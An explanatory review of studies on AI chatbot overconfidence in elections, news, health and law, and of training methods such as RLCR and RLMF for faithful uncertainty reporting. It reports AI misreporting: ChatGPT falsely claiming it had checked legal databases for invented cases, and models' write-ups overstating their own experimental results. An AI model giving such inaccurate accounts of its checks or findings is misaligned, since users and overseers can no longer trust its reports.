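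In another of Full Fact's examples, Gemini reported on 4 August that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had calculated the figure itself, by subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result wrongly included the people who arrived on 1 August. The error was small, but a reader would take the figure for an official statistic.

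These examples don't give an error rate. Five chatbots answering 22 questions a day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers. Full Fact describes the overall picture as mixed.

Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes another test that used repetition, during Hungary's 2026 election. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters, each with the views of one party on the ballot, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Gemini how each should vote. The chatbots sometimes gave materially different advice in response to identical information. Some prompts asked for a percentage match with each party. A percentage looks like a measurement, but a 70% match means little if the chatbot gives a very different figure when asked again.

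### News

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger study, run with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common of these problems was poor sourcing (31% of answers), such as citing a page that didn't support the claim, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

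The 45% is not a rate of overconfidence. The journalists didn't rate tone separately, and an answer can be correct and suitably cautious but still have a bad link. The evidence of overconfidence comes from individual answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which lists "over-confident tone" among the ways an answer can fail, includes two in which the wording clearly went too far:

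- A Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the news site 1tv.ge and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not.
- A Czech broadcaster asked whether surrogacy was legal in the Czech Republic, where no law either permits or forbids it. Perplexity described it as completely banned.

In both cases Perplexity treated a lack of information as a definite "no". The first answer was overconfident regardless of what Musk did, because something can be true even if a site doesn't mention it.

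The chatbots did worse on stories that were still changing. 47% of the answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for weeks after an earthquake, so a careful answer would give the date of the count.

The chatbots also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* cites a larger change in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The share of questions that chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. These figures don't prove overconfidence, because a chatbot can express doubt in its answer. But they mean users now have to rely almost entirely on an answer's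 wording to learn that the chatbot is unsure.

Accuracy seems to be improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% right, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. The questions were multiple-choice, so the scores don't show how sure the chatbots would have sounded in their own words.

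### Voting rules

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's suggestions for popular searches. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

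NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. NPR doesn't quote Claude's wording, so we can't tell whether the answer was overconfident. Tim Chambers, whose firm did the research, told NPR that chatbots give answers in a "very authoritative, very convincing way", but that is a general impression, and the published figures count only errors, not how often chatbots hedged.

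If all the chatbots' answers about voting in this test were unhedged, a flat statement would be right about 86% of the time overall and about 67% of the time for Claude. Both figures are well short of the near certainty that people usually read into a flat statement.

In the same test, 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The chatbots may have been more cautious in Spanish because they had less information in that language, but the figures include technical failures, so they don't show exactly how often the chatbots declined to answer.

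Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

### Why error rates differ so much

Other tests of chatbots on elections have produced very different figures. States United's *AI and Elections* found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in its first round, in 2025. It found none in its second round, although many answers still left out information voters would need. According to CyberScoop, the two rounds together covered nearly a thousand answers, and the second took place in three swing states.

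Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported much higher rates. In spring 2026, it found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In the autumn, its figure for eight chatbots was nearly 40%, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Digital Trends also mentions a test by Demos, a British think tank, during Scotland's election.

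| Test | Subject | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| States United, 2026 round | Voting in three US states, two chatbots | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | US voting rules, seven chatbots | 13.9% |
| Demos, 2026 | Scottish election, five chatbots | 34.1% |
| Forum AI, spring 2026 | US elections, four chatbots | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | US elections, eight chatbots | nearly 40% |

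The tests may be consistent with one another despite these differences. They used different questions and counted different things as errors. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error because they contain more claims. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, a one-claim answer is wrong 3% of the time, while a ten-claim answer contains at least one error 26% of the time.

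Products change during testing too. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now had access to voting information that a specialist organization compiles with state and local officials. A user who asked about a deadline in late October may therefore have got a better answer than the researchers did in September.

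None of these figures measures how often overconfidence occurs in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, with checked answers and a record of how certain each answer sounded. The tests concentrate on subjects where mistakes are likely or would do harm. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the chatbots' confidence even more misleading than their errors, but it gives no measure of that confidence.

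A count of errors also doesn't show whether chatbots leave people worse informed, since people might have learned even less from a search engine or a friend. UK AISI, a government body, reports in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information around a national election. It found little evidence that talking to chatbots left people less informed. The chatbots could still have had a substantial error rate if most of what people learned was true.

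### Weak evidence on health questions

The most accurate answer to many health questions is that nobody knows for certain. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, grades the certainty of the evidence for a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) cites a study of 1,567 health interventions from a random sample of Cochrane reviews. About 10% had high-certainty evidence on their main outcome, 30% moderate, 34% low and 24% very low.

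Suppose someone asks whether magnesium helps people sleep, and the evidence is a few small trials with slightly positive results. A model could answer "Magnesium improves sleep" or "A few small trials suggest that magnesium improves sleep, but a better trial could easily change this." Both answers favor magnesium, but only the second shows how weak the evidence is. The first could still accurately reflect the model's own confidence, if thousands of web pages recommending magnesium have led it to give that answer every time.

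McNeil argues that this happens often, because the amount of text about a treatment reflects its popularity rather than the quality of its trials. The argument is plausible, but he founded Metafact, a service that assesses health claims, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also goes too far in treating chatbots as unreliable whenever the evidence is below high certainty. Moderate-certainty evidence is often good enough to act on, and the questions people ask chatbots aren't a random sample of Cochrane reviews.

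According to BMJ (2026), researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 for a study published in *BMJ Open*. They asked each chatbot 50 questions worded to nudge it towards a wrong answer. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds of those on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

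But every question in that study had a clear answer based on evidence. The results show that chatbots make more errors in fields with patchier research, not that they describe weak evidence as strong. The two refusals don't show that chatbots overstate evidence either, since a chatbot can answer a question while explaining that the evidence is poor.

For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Christopher Polzak and colleagues gave 24 language models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and asked them questions the reviews had answered, including some where the reviewers had concluded that a treatment's effect was uncertain. The models tended to be overconfident, and unlike the human experts, none was sceptical enough of low-quality studies. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the models were given the studies. However, they had to give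 their conclusions in a fixed format, and a chatbot writing freely might add warnings that this test would miss.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is another way to check for overconfidence. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on a study that asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 research claims was true or false. The researchers asked about each claim ten times in exactly the same words, and in several cases ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A user who asks once sees only one of those answers. The question was partly at fault, though, because asking for "true" or "false" left little room to express doubt.

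The "D" in the headline is harsher than the results. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers then adjusted for guessing:

(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%

On this scale, random guessing scores zero, so 60% is not the share of claims that ChatGPT judged correctly.

### Summaries that go further than the study

People also ask chatbots to summarize research, and anyone can check the wording of a summary against the source. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for summaries that made broader claims than the original, for example by changing a past-tense result into a general statement in the present tense or turning a finding into a recommendation.

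In one case, the original text said a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". The summary implies that the procedure will be safe for other patients too, when the original described only the patients in one study. It also adds that the procedure works, but a surgeon can perform an operation successfully without curing the patient.

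DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made such overgeneralizations in 26% to 73% of cases. Claude did much better. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralization more likely.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by human experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the ratio of percentages is smaller. For example, if 20% of the human summaries contained one, the odds would be 0.25. The models' odds would then be 1.21, which means that about 55% of their summaries would contain one, less than three times the human share.

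A summary should convey what a study found, and if it drops the limits the authors put on their claims, the reader can't tell whether the treatment worked in one group of patients or in general. The broader claim can still be true, since some authors are more cautious than their data require. These results are good evidence of overstatement because they don't depend on a guess about what the model "believed". They come from models released by early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

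### Invented court decisions

The best-known legal case is Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca in New York, over a knee injury he said a serving cart had caused on a flight. In 2023 his lawyers filed a document that cited several court decisions nobody else could find. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research, and it had invented the decisions. ChatGPT's words became part of the court record.

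Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the case did exist. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

This was clearly an overconfident error, because ChatGPT claimed to have checked both databases when it couldn't search either. When the user questioned it directly, it stood by its answer, which reassured him instead of warning him. This was an early version of ChatGPT, and newer chatbots can search the web.

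Courts in many countries have since dealt with other filings that contained invented citations. Most of these cases are weaker evidence about chatbots' wording, because the court sees the filing but not the conversation, in which the chatbot may have advised the lawyer to check the citations. The number of cases also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on a chatbot without causing trouble.

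### Reports on a model's own experiments

A model that carries out research produces both the evidence and the description of it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a new method of training AI. It compared their results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

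The results came from the models' own experiments, so obscure facts and outdated web pages can't explain the overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was similarly overconfident about which conjectures it could prove. Epoch AI's finding covers only two models and one task, and an overstated write-up can come from a mistake in the analysis as well as from a confident style. Either way, a reader who sees only the write-up would have to check the experimental data or repeat the experiments to discover how little the method had achieved.

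## Can a model be trained to report its uncertainty faithfully?

Developers already ask for this in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a hard question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence.

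These aims can conflict. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time it is asked, it is being transparent about its confidence when it states the misconception without hedging, but that is also the worst outcome in OpenAI's ranking. Each aim has its own training methods. Some reward a model for matching its confidence to the truth, and others reward it for matching its confidence to how consistent its answers would be if it were asked again.

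### Rewarding accurate confidence

From the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence q. The reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

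where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets its highest average score, p², by reporting the true chance. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, but only 0.24 if it reports 95%. An answer with a 30% chance scores 0.09 on average if the model reports 30%.

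The reward needs both parts, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With the logarithmic loss instead of the squared gap, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by an absurd answer at 0%. The squared gap keeps the absurd answer from scoring higher because it never exceeds 1.

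However, RLCR doesn't train a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, even a wild guess earns at least as much as an answer that is certain to be wrong. The exam penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues make some guesses score worse than abstaining.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, but in two thirds of cases they left out one or both of the paragraphs it needed. The table also shows averages for six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

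| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
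| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy. But much of the improvement came from bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

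The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained only for right answers reduced its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training on the model's own answers

RLCR needs questions with known answers. Eikema and colleagues did without them by training models on their own answers, with hedges added to reflect how consistent those answers were. A model answered each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. The researchers compared each answer with the other nine and picked a hedge from a fixed scale based on how many agreed, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and "certain" above that. Another language model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the researchers then trained the original model on the hedged answers.

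For OLMo2 13B, an open model, training raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) on new PopQA questions from 0.52 to 0.78. The score was almost as high on two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Constant moderate hedging, which an earlier section showed can score 0.75, doesn't explain this result. More than half of the trained model's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", and a model that always expressed such low confidence would score below 0.6. The confidence expressed in the trained model's answers must therefore rise and fall with agreement to a useful degree.

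Those hedges can make strange sentences, though. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model sometimes answered that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. A reader would take this as a denial, but he was one of the model's many guesses. "I don't know" would be clearer, but the fixed scale doesn't include it.

### Metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also use sampling agreement, but they calculate it afresh during training and add a test of the model's self-knowledge. Their method, RLMF, works as follows:

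1. The model writes 32 responses to a question, with a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence.
2. A judge model checks each sentence against the sampled responses to find its sampling agreement.
3. A sentence counts as faithful if its stated confidence is within 0.1 of its agreement. F is the share of faithful sentences in the response.
4. The model sees its own response and gives a number P from 0 to 1 for how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The accuracy of this judgement is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
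5. Training makes a response more likely if it earned more than the average of the 32, and less likely if it earned less. The difference from the average is called the advantage.

The advantage combines two parts:

advantage = (o − average o) + (f − average f) × (1 + Z)

Here f is the reward for faithfulness, and o is the sum of the rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct format. The factor 1 + Z applies only to responses with above-average faithfulness.

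For example, suppose a response has four sentences with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and agreements of 0.85, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. All but the third are faithful, so F is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and the faithfulness part of the advantage doubles. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and that part is multiplied by 1.75. Among equally faithful responses, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted more accurately.

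The researchers also use the model to choose its training questions. Before training, the model answers a pool of PopQA questions and rates from 0 to 100 how well the wording of each answer matches its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

After training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns each sentence's score into words. It receives the response, a list of suitable hedges for each score, and instructions about style and audience, so a developer can change the style without retraining. However, the product must run a second model on every response.

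Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions covering obscure facts, science, mathematics, unanswerable questions, false statements and language understanding. The table gives average scores on cMFG*, the variant of the faithfulness measure that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

| Training or prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
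| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the factor 1 + Z | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With a metacognitive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, so the two small models became more faithful than much larger ones. Their accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. On PopQA, RLMF worked about equally well at all levels of internal confidence, so using the same wording every time can't explain its score there.

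The paper reports gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, but the 63% comes from Qwen, which did worse with the standard version than with no training. The gain for Llama was 9%. The factor 1 + Z is never below 1, so it also gives faithfulness more weight overall. This comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the model's self-judgements caused the improvement.

The evidence that RLMF generalizes from one subject to others is also weaker than it looks. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but the researchers first taught the models the response format with examples from all ten sets. The confidence numbers in those examples came from sampling agreement, so the models had already seen faithful ratings for every kind of question in the test.

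In the human evaluation, people preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Eikema and colleagues' method in 98% of comparisons for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. This isn't surprising, since the latter method keeps repeating phrases like "It is almost impossible that". The evaluation shows that the rewritten hedges read well, but it doesn't show that they helped people judge which answers to trust.

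### Steering the hedges

Developers can also make a model hedge more without retraining it, by steering it, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a pattern from the difference between a model's activity when it expressed doubt and when it sounded confident. Adding this pattern to the model's activity made it hedge more, and a pattern taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on others.

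They then applied it only where a detector predicted an error, with a strength that depended on the gap between two kinds of uncertainty:

strength = semantic entropy − expressed uncertainty

Both range from 0 to 1, and the strength is zero if the gap is negative. When a model's answers vary widely but sound certain, the strength is high and pushes the model towards expressing doubt.

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 32.4% of answers to 22.3%, averaged over three sets of questions. Most of this drop, 6.7 of the 10.1 percentage points, came from the model declining to answer questions it had previously got wrong. The other 3.4 points were errors that it still made but now hedged. Its share of right answers also fell by 2.1 points.

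Random changes of the same strength to the model's activity, on the same questions, produced more than two fifths of the reduction. So some of the benefit came from disturbing the model when it was likely to be wrong, though the chosen direction clearly added to it.

### Training on the reader's forecasts

A hedge can match the model's confidence and still mislead readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges a text by the forecasts people make after reading it, and defines a model as calibrated if its readers' probabilities are calibrated.

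In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B wrote several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combined these into one paragraph that stated how often each claim appeared, and Llama was trained on the combined paragraphs. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the right answer.

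The logarithm would have encouraged deliberate errors in RLCR, but it doesn't here because the reward depends on how much probability the reader gives to the correct answer. A paragraph that supports only an absurd answer therefore earns a very low score. The reward also favors mentioning several plausible answers when the model is uncertain which is right.

People who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The researchers told both groups to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies to readers who depend entirely on the model. With simulated readers, calibration also improved on scientific and biomedical questions. The trained model's calibration was comparable to that of GPT-4, which had far more knowledge, so a model doesn't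 need extensive knowledge to describe its uncertainty well.

The method also worked on biographies, a task the model was not trained on, though some individual hedges were poor. In a paragraph about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so the doubt was justified but the alternatives were misleading.

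### A preregistered failure

Gemma 3 4B put its confidence at the top of the scale for nearly every answer. Cacioli tried to train it to give better ratings, but the attempt failed. This negative result is more credible because he published his plan and criteria for success in advance.

Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then was trained to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training data included only questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan was to stop if this happened.

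The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the remaining 1,107 questions had a target of 95%, so Gemma could fit the data by writing 95% every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control version trained with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the information in the targets and not from practice with the format. But the trained model gave almost all its answers a rating of either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those rated 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy was still only 49.7%.

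Cacioli describes this as distilling the model's self-consistency into its ratings, but the targets are based on how many of its answers were right. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer all ten times, the target would be 5%, although a faithful rating would be close to 100%. The follow-up therefore shows that a small model can learn to recognize many of its errors, which is a different skill from reporting how consistent its answers are.

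### Is faithfulness the easier target?

Yona and colleagues argue that developers have a better chance of making models faithful than of eliminating their errors. A model may never be able to recognize all its errors, but to be faithful it only has to detect its internal confidence, say 0.6, and choose words to match. The correct report depends only on the model's internal state, so developers can measure faithfulness without knowing whether the model's answers are true.

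Reporting uncertainty faithfully also lets a model share useful answers that it would otherwise withhold. If a model has 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, and it must avoid errors, it has to withhold them all, including about 60 right ones. If it may hedge, it can give all 100 as guesses. Yona and colleagues compare this to the way a doctor gains patients' trust by separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses, not by knowing everything.

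Training results suggest that a model can learn to report its uncertainty faithfully, up to a point. Eikema and colleagues' method greatly improved faithfulness without an answer key, which improving accuracy would require. However, information inside the network isn't necessarily easy to report, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't reveal the best first move, even though the rules determine it. The model has to predict within one run how often its answers would agree over many runs. That seems feasible for short answers, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that small add-ons could often predict how a model's answers would be distributed. It is harder for long reasoning, where the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

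#### Labels that go out of date

Yona and colleagues point out a problem with their own proposal. A hedge in a training example reflects the model's uncertainty when the example was created, but training then changes the model. If the model has since learned a fact, training it to say "I don't know" about that fact teaches it to express doubt it no longer has.

In Cacioli's experiment, the training targets described a model that answered 57% of questions correctly, but after training the model answered only 50% correctly, so the targets no longer matched it. The problem was smaller for Eikema and colleagues, who found that the distribution of answers hardly changed during training. Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem, because RLMF compares each stated confidence with responses from the current version of the model, and RLCR checks each one against the current answer.

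Later training, a new temperature setting or access to a search engine could still undo the match between a model's stated and actual uncertainty. Developers would need to train for faithfulness near the end and repeat the measurements after each change. That adds work but doesn't make faithful reporting impossible.

#### Doubt as a style

Training might only teach a model a rule such as hedging on rare names, which can earn a good faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues call this imitation a fundamental scientific risk. Cacioli's shuffled control can't rule it out, because it shows only that the ratings depend on something about the question and answer, which could be the subject or the wording. RLMF's extra test has the same weakness, because a model could learn which types of question it usually rates well without examining its own state.

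Steering is less open to this objection, because an outside program measures how much the answers vary and sets the amount of doubt to match. For a trained model, researchers could change its internal confidence without changing the question, for example by training it on many documents about one obscure village until it answers questions about that village consistently. If the model's hedges reflect its internal state, they should disappear for that village but remain for similar ones.

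This objection seems the most serious of the three for the claim that training makes models report their own state. It matters less to a user who only needs a warning, since even a crude rule can flag many doubtful answers. But the rule will fail on unusual questions, and the user can't tell when.

#### Faithful reports of false beliefs

Training for faithfulness doesn't correct what a model has learned. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

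Faithfulness training could make a model's errors harder to notice. A model can close the gap between its stated and internal confidence by changing either one. If it learned to give the same answer every time it was asked a given question, and to state 100% confidence, its reports would be perfectly faithful, but users would get no warning of its errors. RLMF also rewards accuracy and calibration, partly to prevent faithfulness from improving at their expense.

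Those rewards don't fully remove the conflict. For Llama, RLMF improved the Brier score of internal confidence from 0.33 to 0.26, but ordinary reinforcement learning improved it to 0.20. The more faithful model's internal confidence therefore predicted less accurately whether its answers were correct. For Qwen, RLMF had the better score, 0.19 against 0.26, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

When developers have reliable answers, as in mathematics or established medical facts, rewarding a model for agreement with the truth protects users better than rewarding it for faithfulness. Faithfulness is more useful for the many questions whose answers nobody has checked.

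Neither kind of training teaches a model to explain why it is unsure. Yona and colleagues note that "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" call for different responses from the user, although both could accompany a confidence of 50%. The user can clarify the question after the first reply and search for the answer after the second. RLCR's penalty and RLMF's faithfulness reward apply only to the number, so a model scores no better for explaining that its 50% rests on two conflicting web pages or on none.
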